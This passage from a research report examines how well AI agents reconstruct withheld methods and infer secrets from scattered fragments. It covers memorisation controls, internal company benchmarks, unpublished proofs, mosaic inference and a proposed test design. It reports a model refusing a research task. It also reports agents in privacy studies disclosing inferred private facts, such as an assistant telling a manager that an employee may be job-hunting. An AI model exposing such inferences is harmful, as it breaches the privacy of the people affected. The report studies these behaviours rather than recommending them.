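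Memory is harder to rule out as an explanation for Claude Opus 5's success. It was the only agent to match the original from the abstract alone, and its code in those runs overlapped most with the original. But when Opus had the paper, the overlap fell to 1.6% and its score rose. If Opus had succeeded mainly by copying remembered code, we would expect its score to fall with the overlap. Opus may still have remembered design choices that neither check could detect.

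The judge probably flagged some runs for recall by mistake. It flagged 14 of the 36 runs in which the agent had the paper, compared with 10 of the 36 in which it had only the abstract. An agent with the paper has less need to rely on memory, so the judge may have mistaken details from the paper for recall. All three flags for the molecule tool, whose code was never public, came from runs in which Qwen3.8 had the paper.

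The average code overlap for RFdiffusion3, released in September 2025, never exceeded 0.3%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues see little evidence of memorisation for either RFdiffusion3 or the closed molecule tool. That makes the molecule tool's result the cleaner one, though the task was easy.

### Match rates on papers too new to remember

Chen and colleagues, whose models guessed a paper's idea from its reference list, used dates instead. They found the earliest date on which each of their 643 papers became public and compared it with the models' cutoffs. The latest cutoff was Kimi K3's, which they put at 22 March 2026, and 236 of the papers appeared after that. On those papers, 31.1% of the four-model system's guesses matched, compared with 36.0% on the full set:

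| Field | All papers | Papers after 22 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Astronomy | 36.5% | 33.0% |
| Chemistry | 38.4% | 31.7% |
| Materials | 40.1% | 31.8% |
| Medicine | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Physics | 36.4% | 28.7% |
| Average | 36.0% | 31.1% |

Comparing the newer papers with the full set understates the difference, because the full set includes them. The match rate was 8.5 points lower on newer papers than on older ones. For single models, the average difference was 2.7 points.

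The 8.5-point difference does not isolate the effect of memory, because the two groups contain different papers and the newer ones may have been harder to guess for other reasons. For example, many of the works they cite are probably also recent. A model that has never read about those works has to rely on their abstracts, while it may know the debate around an older paper well. It would then do worse on newer papers even if it had not memorised any answers.

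The split could also hide some memorisation. Chen and colleagues had no usable training cutoff from Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, so they estimated one by subtracting 116 days from the model's release date. That was the shortest known gap between cutoff and release among the Claude, GPT and Gemini models. If Moonshot's gap was shorter, some of the "new" papers may have been in Kimi K3's training data.

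Gemini 3.1 Pro is a useful check because its cutoff is much earlier, at the end of January 2025. Only 5.1% of the papers were public by then, yet 8.9% of its guesses matched. Even if it had matched those older papers at three times its usual rate, they would account for only about 15% of its matches. Kimi K3 could have seen up to 63% of the papers, and its match rate was only slightly higher, at 10.0%. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but it suggests that most matches don't come from memory.

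Chen and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't necessarily store every paper in its training data. They cite research predicting that when a model has trained on far more text than it can hold, it is close to impossible to tell whether an average document was in that text. However, testers tend to choose famous papers, which are not average documents because thousands of other pages discuss them.

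### Models that have read only old text

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text from before a certain date. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed such a test for artificial general intelligence, The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity.

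The model has plenty of relevant material from up to that date. By 1911, Einstein had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and that gravity bends light. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, but nobody had a convincing explanation.

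The answer would also be unusually easy to grade. In 1911, Einstein calculated that starlight passing close to the Sun should bend by 0.83 arcseconds, and general relativity predicts about twice that. A model that predicted the larger figure and accounted for Mercury's orbit would have a functional match, and graders could check its equations to see whether it had found the same theory.

Researchers have begun to build models of this kind. Ranke-4B, a project from Zurich and Cologne, is a family of small models with training-data cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, intended mainly for studying the past. Each model learned from about 80 billion tokens of text, whereas current frontier models learn from trillions. If a model that small failed to derive general relativity, we would learn little about whether a stronger one could.

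More computing power would not remove this problem, because only a limited amount of text survives from before 1911. Today's models also get much of their reasoning skill from a later stage of training on modern problems and worked solutions. Adding that stage could expose a historical model to modern physics, but without it the model might be too weak to test. Scanned copies of old books can also introduce modern material, since they may have a modern preface or the wrong date.

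The prompt could also leak the answer, as some prompts did in *AInstein*. For example, asking for a theory in which matter curves space and time would give away most of general relativity.

### Problems from inside OpenAI

Unpublished work avoids most of these difficulties, and AI companies have a lot of it. OpenAI built a test called OpenAI-Proof Q&A from 20 of its own research and engineering problems. Each had delayed a major project by at least a day and had taken a team more than a day to solve, and some had affected large training runs. A model gets the code and the records of the failed or puzzling experiments, and has to explain what went wrong. The withheld answer is a diagnosis rather than a method, but finding it takes much of the same know-how.

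OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, give the best score among the models compared each time:

| System card | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | GPT-5 Thinking | 2% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | 8.33% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.8% |

With 20 problems, even the highest of these scores equals fewer than two solved problems per run, so the differences between models mean very little. The newest model did not score highest in either of the last two cards, although these models were improving quickly on other tests.

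A review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test conditions, which is another explanation for the scores. OpenAI therefore dropped the test from its card for GPT-5.6 in July 2026. If half of the problems were unsolvable, a score of 8.33% would mean that the model had solved about 17% of the rest. The September card for GPT-6 Astra also left the test out, so there are no scores on it for the strongest models.

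Models have done better on a related test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-5.5's median score was 50.5%, about the same as GPT-5.4 Thinking's. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, and Astra reached 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41 bugs. When OpenAI sorted the bugs by how long they had originally taken to fix, GPT-5.5 was less reliable on the longer ones, even though it could pass with a partial explanation that would have let the researcher make progress again.

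Models do best when someone tells them what to build. In another OpenAI test, Monorepo-Bench, a person describes a change to the company's private code, the model makes it, and hidden tests check the result. By July 2026, models did so well that the test had become less useful for comparing them.

These three tests suggest that models can work with code they have presumably never seen, provided that the prompt or the evidence points clearly enough to the answer. But the problems that were harder for the models were also harder for OpenAI's own staff, so the tests can't separate the effect of a vaguer description from that of a more difficult problem. A bug is also easier to search for than an original idea, because something in the code is wrong and the records usually contain some trace of it.

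Outsiders have to trust that OpenAI kept the answers out of its training data. The company has good reason to be careful, since it uses the scores to judge whether its models are becoming dangerous.

The Astra card also includes SRE-Bench, which tests whether models can work out how a program operates without its source code. The 262 files come from 19 privately developed programs, so there is no public source code to remember. A model can examine and run each file, and must meet six objectives to solve it. With four attempts at each file, Astra solved 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%.

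Those scores can't be compared with the ones on *ProgramBench*, where agents may not look inside the file and must produce a full working copy. SRE-Bench more closely matches the situation of a customer who has the program itself.

### Ten proofs that only their authors knew

Mathematics suits this kind of test because a proof can be checked without comparing it with the original. In February 2026, mathematicians from Stanford, Yale, Harvard and other universities released First Proof, a set of ten research problems whose solutions they had not published. The problems came from their own recent work in fields ranging from algebraic topology to probability. The withheld method is each author's proof, and the partial description is the problem statement. Any valid proof counts, so this is a test of functional match.

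OpenAI tried the problems with an internal model still in training and claimed to have solved six, but later accepted that one of the proofs was wrong. According to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI described the effort as a rushed side project whose methodology "leaves a lot to be desired".

The main doubt is how much help the model had. For the sixth problem, the prompt suggested a particular style of argument, named after earlier work in the same area, and warned that the setup would need hard thought. By suggesting the right style of argument, an expert had supplied much of the central idea. The model still had to make the argument work, which may have been most of the work, but a rival trying to reconstruct a secret proof would not have an expert to suggest the approach.

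Anthropic also notes that GPT-5.2 Pro had apparently solved some of the problems before the set came out. That makes solutions from a later OpenAI model less surprising, though it doesn't suggest that either model had seen the authors' proofs. A more basic limit is that later models can learn the proofs once they are public, so the authors have to keep supplying new problems.

First Proof adds that much of modern research consists of working out what the question is, and here the model is given the question. Anyone who reads a company's announcement of what its new method achieves is also given the question, but someone who doesn't know that a method exists has to find the question as well as the answer.

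The answer to a physics problem solved the same month could not have come from memory, because nobody had found it before. Physicists studying gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, had found that a type of collision long assumed impossible at the simplest level of approximation could occur under special conditions. They worked out the formulas for small numbers of gluons by hand, but these quickly became very long. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, noticed a pattern and proposed a compact formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model independently derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

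Anthropic stresses that the model did not choose where to look. The physicists picked the special conditions, drawing on earlier research. The model's task was similar to reconstructing something from a very good partial description, because the cases worked out by hand nearly determined the answer, though no human had spotted it yet. Companies that publish many results of a secret formula might expose the formula in the same way.

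### The co-scientist and the borrowed tails

The best-known claim that an AI reproduced an unpublished finding comes from biology. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying why certain pieces of DNA, which use viruses to spread between bacteria, appear in many bacterial species when those viruses usually infect only a few. Each piece of DNA can build its own protective shell but lacks the tail it needs to enter a cell. The team had discovered that the shells pick up tails from several different viruses, and that the tail determines which species they can enter.

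Before publishing this, they gave the question to Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. After about two days, its top suggestion was that the shells use tails from a variety of viruses to reach more species. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

Much of the answer had already been published, though no paper contained all of it. The prompt included background on the DNA and references to published work. New Scientist reported in March 2025 that this material included the team's own 2023 paper, which had shown that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The remaining step was to infer that the tails could come from a wider range of viruses. The team had been slow to consider this because they assumed that a shell could only take a tail from a virus infecting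 the same cell. The system may have reached the answer faster simply because it did not start from that assumption.

Penadés replied that everything had been published, "but in different bits", and that the system had put the bits together. That is a fair description of mosaic inference, and it is a real achievement if the bits were hard to combine, but it is less clear that they were. For a reader who knows that the shells steal tails and is asked how they get into so many species, different tails are a fairly natural guess. Nobody reported what biologists outside the team, or an ordinary language model, would have suggested after reading the same page.

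The case is also weakened by being a single success. It became famous because the answer matched, and a failed attempt on another laboratory's secret would have attracted little attention. Penadés co-wrote Google's 2026 *Nature* paper on the system, so he is not an independent judge of it, though he is one of the few people who knew the hidden answer. The case offers a more solid practical lesson for anyone with a secret, because the team had kept its latest finding private but its earlier publications had already revealed the harder half.

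### When nobody outside can tell

In these cases, somebody knew what the model had been given. In a dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, the two sides disagree about that. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics. About 10,000 agents had found the proof in 88 hours. According to Live Science (September 2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the previous two months could not have influenced its model. Checking the proof doesn't settle the dispute, because it is correct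 on either account. A close resemblance between the two methods wouldn't settle it either, because two groups who know the same literature may well arrive at the same approach. Even a rumour that a certain approach was working would have helped OpenAI decide what its agents should try. OpenAI holds the evidence that could decide the question, such as the agents' instructions and the model's training data.

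## What can these measurements not show about real research secrets?

A company with a secret method wants to know whether a rival could work it out from what outsiders can already see. Test scores measure only how often certain models, on a certain budget, rebuilt methods that the testers already had. Applying those scores to a real secret requires several more assumptions, some much safer than others.

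### Matches and misses

A functional match doesn't show that an agent has recovered the secret or that its copy is valuable. A rival who studied Ellington and colleagues' decision trees, for example, would learn nothing about the neural networks the trees replaced. Muthupandiyan and colleagues point out that a valid molecule may have no biological effect, so a copier with a perfect validity score may still lack what customers pay for.

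A court might care whether the agent matched the method or only the score. According to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information is a trade secret only if it is not generally known, if it has economic value for that reason, and if its holder takes reasonable precautions to protect it. Information that is "readily ascertainable" doesn't qualify. A rival using a reconstruction test to argue that a recipe was readily ascertainable would presumably need a method match, because a different program with the same score wouldn't show that anyone could arrive at the recipe.

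It is also risky to conclude that the owner's lead is safe because a model failed to guess the secret method. The lead lasts only until someone finds any method that works as well. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly found one in Weston and colleagues' test without adopting GPT-6 Astra's strategy. A model's failure to guess the secret is reassuring only if few other methods would work, and failed attempts by capable, strongly motivated rivals would be better evidence of that than the model's wrong guesses.

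### Published methods are an unusual sample

Most tests use published methods. These methods worked, their authors wrote them up to be understood, and they tend to build on other public work, which was probably in the models' training data. A secret method may build on several earlier secret methods. A rival's errors in rebuilding one would then carry over to the next, as o3-mini's did in the speedrun test.

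Companies also choose what to publish. They lose little by publishing a method that is visible in the product anyway, so the methods they keep secret may be the hardest to infer. If so, tests on published methods overstate how well models can reconstruct secret ones.

The measurements could also underestimate how well models guess real secrets. Conferences favor new ideas, while a company may keep quiet about something dull, such as a carefully cleaned dataset or the right order in which to train on it. Models are better at guessing usual choices than unusual ones, so a secret that any competent engineer would eventually try might be easier to guess than the average published idea.

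Some valuable secrets are about what doesn't work. If a laboratory abandoned an approach after six months, a rival who learned of the failure could save the same six months. Tests drawn from successful papers leave this knowledge out, because a failed approach gives a model no program to rebuild or score to match.

OpenAI's tests on its own research problems avoid the bias towards published work, but they have a different selection bias because OpenAI picked problems that its staff had found hard.

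### What the testers give away

Testers usually reveal that a solution exists when they set the task, and sometimes how good it is. An agent that knows a score of 97.5% is possible has a reason to keep working when it reaches 90%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also gave their agents tools to score their own work on the same measure used to evaluate them.

A test that states a secret method's goal gives the model information that real outsiders have only in some cases, such as when a company advertises its tool's benchmark score. If a company halves the price of its model, outsiders know only that something changed, and the cause could be a cheaper training recipe, better chips or a smaller profit margin. If a company never mentions a trick that it uses internally, outsiders may not even know that something changed, and scores from a test that states the goal would exaggerate the danger that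 they could work out the trick.

Outsiders can also know things that the agents in these tests did not. They can hire a company's former employees, go to talks, read job advertisements and query the company's product. Many of the tests cut the agent off from the internet, and none let it consult former employees.

### Low scores and high scores

A low score on one occasion doesn't show that the models tested were unable to do better. The time limit may have been too short, as is possible for RFdiffusion3, or the agents may have stopped early, as they did in *RECLAIM*.

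A test may also leave out the strongest models because they refuse the task. Muthupandiyan and colleagues tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused, so their results come from the strongest models that would attempt the task. Someone trying to copy a method who got the same refusal could switch to an open-weight model. Two of the four models in that test were open-weight.

Many scores are also old. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review from September, lists several tests of research agents, including *PaperBench*, for which it found results only on models from 2024 and 2025. Salle and colleagues' partial rerun of *PaperBench* suggests how outdated such scores can become.

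A low score is therefore a lower bound on how well models could do on the test, but a rival trying to reconstruct a real secret could do worse, because the tested agents may have had help that the rival would lack, such as the original training data. The rival could also have a stronger model, and the tests don't show which difference would matter more.

High scores on small models also don't show that copying a much larger one would be affordable. Muthupandiyan and colleagues acknowledge that ProteinMPNN and the closed molecule tool need far less computing power to train than the largest models. An attempt cost about $19 for ProteinMPNN and $13 for the molecule tool, so a copier can afford many failures. Suppose each guess at a method has an independent 10% chance of being right. Twenty guesses would then have about an 88% chance of including a right one. Testing all twenty would cost $400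 at $20 each, but $100 million if each test needed a $5 million training run.

A rival could reduce that cost by testing the guesses on small models and then paying for one large run. This works for tricks that help at every scale, but not for a method that solves a problem seen only in large runs, such as training that becomes unstable after several weeks. Success with small tools is weak evidence that an agent could reconstruct such a method.

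### One secret is not an average

An average reconstruction rate does not show how much repeated attempts would help a rival recover a particular secret. Suppose models reconstruct 15% of the methods in a test. If each attempt has a 15% chance of recovering any given method, a rival who made ten independent attempts would recover that method about 80% of the time. But if models always recover the same 15% of methods and never recover the rest, ten attempts would do no better than one.

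Chen and colleagues' results were closer to the second case, because their four-model system's extra matches were mostly for papers that a single model had already matched. Repeated attempts by one agent can still vary a lot. With the full RFdiffusion3 paper, Qwen3.8 scored 0%, 0% and 54.7% of the original tool's performance. No attempt scored near the 18.2% average, and even the best one produced structures unlike the original tool's. The owner of a secret would need repeated attempts on that secret to know which pattern applied.

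### Recognising the right guess

A correct guess is much less useful if the guesser can't tell it from the wrong ones. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which agents had promising ideas and gave them up. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and got six days, $3,000 of model usage, and the central question of a paper that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

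Both authors who did the grading noted that the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own initial approaches. But the agents rejected these hypotheses on weak evidence, from tests on small datasets that were synthetic or picked by hand. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The graders rejected both final papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in much the same way.

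A test that scored only the list of early ideas might have counted some of them as matches, even though a rival who read the finished papers would have found them reported as failures.

These measurements involve only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work. The authors' initial approaches may also not have been the ones that eventually worked. Still, being able to run experiments doesn't necessarily help agents learn which of their ideas is right.

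### Fragments in different places

In mosaic inference, the fragments may come from different documents, teams and months, mixed with a lot of irrelevant material. People can piece such fragments together. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, 2026) cites a 1951 case in which public sources alone were enough to reproduce most of a classified order of battle, the list of a military force's units and how they are organised.

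The tests of withheld methods don't recreate these conditions. They usually supply the partial description in one piece. When it comes in many pieces, as with a reference list, someone has already selected the relevant ones. The closest evidence on scattered fragments is about simple facts.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, built 1,000 invented cases. In each case, two or more items that an agent retrieves must together be enough to support a private conclusion, but no single item may be enough. In one example, an assistant preparing an expense report for an employee's manager finds a restaurant bill, a calendar entry for lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. It then tells the manager that the employee may be looking for a new job.

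In tests by Qiao and colleagues, six models disclosed the private conclusion in 88.6% of cases on average. The rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion needed two fragments to 93.4% when it needed five. Every fragment was written to point towards the conclusion, so the cases with five fragments also contained more clues, and the rise doesn't show that more scattered secrets are easier to infer. Each case had only six possible sources, and the agent needed the ones with the clues to do its ordinary task. A real attacker might have thousands of documents and no reason to open the relevant ones.

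Gurung and colleagues add time order by letting the adversary see an agent's web searches in sequence. When the agent was a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, its searches leaked private information in 34.0% of runs. Training the agent only to do its task better raised the rate to 51.8%, while training it to protect privacy as well lowered the rate to 6.5%. How often information leaks therefore depends heavily on how the agent behaves.

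Leakage may also depend on the observer. On the same 100 tasks, Gurung and colleagues measured leakage of 38.3% with StepFun-3.5-Flash as the adversary and 52.0% with Claude Opus 4.7. Each model also judged whether the inferences were right, so some of the difference could come from more lenient judging. Both adversaries saw every search from one task and nothing from any other, so they didn't have to work with missing searches or connect hints that appeared months apart.

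### Hints spread through training data

Hints can also reach a model through its training. A laboratory might train an internal assistant on its own documents after deleting every statement of a secret recipe. The remaining documents could still mention memory limits, failed runs and odd schedule changes, and the assistant might infer the recipe from them.

Out-of-context reasoning is the use of facts from training that are absent from the prompt. Research on it began with facts that the training data explicitly stated. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces it to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot called Pangolin, which speaks German. When later prompted as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although the prompt didn't mention the language.

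In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could infer a fact that no training document stated. They labelled Paris "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on its distances and directions from known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. Each training example gave only one distance or direction, which was too little to identify the city. They then asked the model which city this was, what country it was in and what people ate there, without showing the distances again. The model often answered correctly and consistently did better than a baseline designed to account for lucky guesses.

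Other models inferred how biased a coin was from individual flips, or wrote down a mathematical function after seeing only its inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. But performance was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions.

These experiments show that deleting a fact from the training data doesn't always keep a model from learning it, but they differ greatly from reconstructing a secret method. Treutlein and colleagues supplied about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, all on the same subject, whereas a company's documents might contain a dozen hints of different kinds. The model also already knew about Paris and only had to connect the label to it, but it would have no existing knowledge of a new method.

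Later work has mostly extended the range of things that models can infer. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a study by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained on insecure code could report that its code is insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studied whether models can use facts from earlier training to explain new examples of behaviour. Both studies concern short descriptions of behaviour, which are much simpler than procedures with many parts.

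*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data prevented the model from gaining the targeted capabilities. The filter removed whole documents, so it probably removed many of the hints as well. A laboratory that deleted only the sentences stating its training recipe would get less protection. Deleting every document related to training would make its assistant much less useful.

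### Reading, leaking and guessing

Al Ameen's September 2026 study measured what models can infer from a company's public record, such as its web pages, official filings and job advertisements. Al Ameen wrote 128 questions that a competitor or investor might ask and applied them to 16 firms, whose private facts were known because the firms were invented. Four language models each received a firm's entire public record.

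Al Ameen splits the score on such a test into three parts:

score = leakage rate × reading accuracy + lucky guesses

The leakage rate is the share of answers that the public record supports. Reading accuracy is the share of those answers that the model gets right. The lucky-guess rate is the share of all answers that the model gets right without support from the record. Suppose the record supports 20% of the answers, and the model gets three quarters of those right and correctly guesses another 10% of all answers. It scores 25%, but only 15 points come from the record.

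Always guessing the most common answer to each question was right in 479 of 1,842 cases (26%), because the answer to a question such as whether a firm is about to be acquired is usually no. The best of the four language models got 212 right. The models had instructions to say when the evidence was insufficient, so they guessed less freely, but a test that reported only the total number of correct answers would still have ranked blind guessing above all of them.

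For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six systems tested (four models and two versions of Al Ameen's own software) gave a correct answer for any firm. Some of these questions concerned things that companies rarely publish, such as how many months of cash they have left. But the public record may support some of the answers, because better systems can find more in it. When Al Ameen added the sixth system, the number of questions that none answered correctly fell from 61 to 56.

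The evidence a model cites is also an unreliable guide to whether its answer is right. Among answers whose quotations were all accurate, between 49% and 73% were correct, depending on the model. Some of these correct answers were still guesses. The quotations established the answer in only 35 of 54 cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3 of 98 for Llama 3.1. A rival who trusted every inference that came with an accurate quotation would make many mistakes.

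Al Ameen also planted 235 plainly stated facts in new articles about the firms. The models recovered between 51% and 73% of them, although the automatic grader couldn't grade some answers. So when a model fails to infer something, it may have missed information stated in the text, a mistake that a better model would correct.

In a further test, Al Ameen rewrote the sentences behind 188 of the planted facts to be vaguer but still true, and all four models then failed to recover nearly every one. These facts were easy to hide because each appeared in only one place. A training recipe might leave traces in hiring, hardware orders and published results, and hiding a trace can create a new one. Al Ameen describes investors who had estimated a retailer's sales from its consecutive order numbers. The retailer began to skip numbers, and investigators detected the skipping by timing their counts.

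The firms are invented, and the answers are short facts rather than methods. But any score for reconstructing a method combines the same three parts, and a no-fragment control can measure how well the model would do by guessing or from general knowledge.

### A test that would answer the question

An owner could measure the danger to a real secret much more directly:

1. Choose an unpublished method. Before the test, write down which parts of it are essential for a method match, and what score would count as a functional match.
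2. Collect the fragments that an outsider could plausibly get, such as a benchmark result, a job advertisement and a sanitised summary. Check that none reveals the method alone, and mix them with irrelevant documents from the same period.
3. Release the fragments in stages, in the order in which they would have leaked. Use a fresh copy of the agent at each stage, so that its earlier mistakes don't affect the result.
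4. Run a no-fragment control with the same model, tools and budget, in which the agent gets only the goal.
5. Repeat every condition many times, and make the agent commit to one answer each time as well as listing its alternatives.
6. Have the owner grade the answers for both kinds of match, without knowing which condition each came from.
7. Give human experts the same fragments and a comparable amount of time.

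Suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts without any leaked fragments and in 45% with all of them. The fragments add 15 percentage points, so keeping every one of them secret would lower the success rate only to 30%. Someone who saw only the 45% would attribute all of it to the leaks.

With 20 attempts in each condition, the result would be 6 successes without the fragments and 9 with them, a difference that could easily be luck. With 100 attempts in each and the same success rates, the fragments' true contribution could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 28 percentage points. These figures would also apply only to the one secret tested, so a company that wanted a general policy would have to test many secrets.

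The stages help to show whether the agent is combining fragments. Suppose its success rate stays at about 30% after the first two fragments and rises to 45% after the third. The third fragment may be so revealing that it would have the same effect alone. The company can test this by giving the agent only that fragment. If the rate is 44%, the company should protect that document. If it is 31%, the danger comes from the combination, and checking documents one at a time would miss it.

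The agent can also be compared with human experts. If they succeed as often as the agent, the secret was already exposed to any rival that could afford to hire them, and the agent mainly makes the attempt cheaper. If the agent does much better, older judgements about what is safe to release may no longer hold.

Parts of this design already exist. Kirgis and colleagues used unpublished papers and had the authors grade the results, but they didn't vary the information given to the model or include a control. *Into the Unknown* (2026) has experts propose unpublished follow-ups to existing papers. The agent gets a paper with its code and data, carries out a follow-up, and is graded on a rubric that scientists have checked. This tests whether the agent can do new research in a given direction, but there is no hidden method for it to match.

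The main obstacles are practical. The owner would have to keep the fragments and answers away from any outside company that might train on them, perhaps by running an open-weight model on its own machines. That would rule out some of the strongest models. Owners may also read their own idea into a vague answer or refuse to recognize it in a good one, so a second grader who knows the method should mark a sample. A company that found its secrets easy to infer would also have little reason to publish the result. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could reduce this publication bias by running the test at several companies and agreeing in advance to publish the combined success rates.
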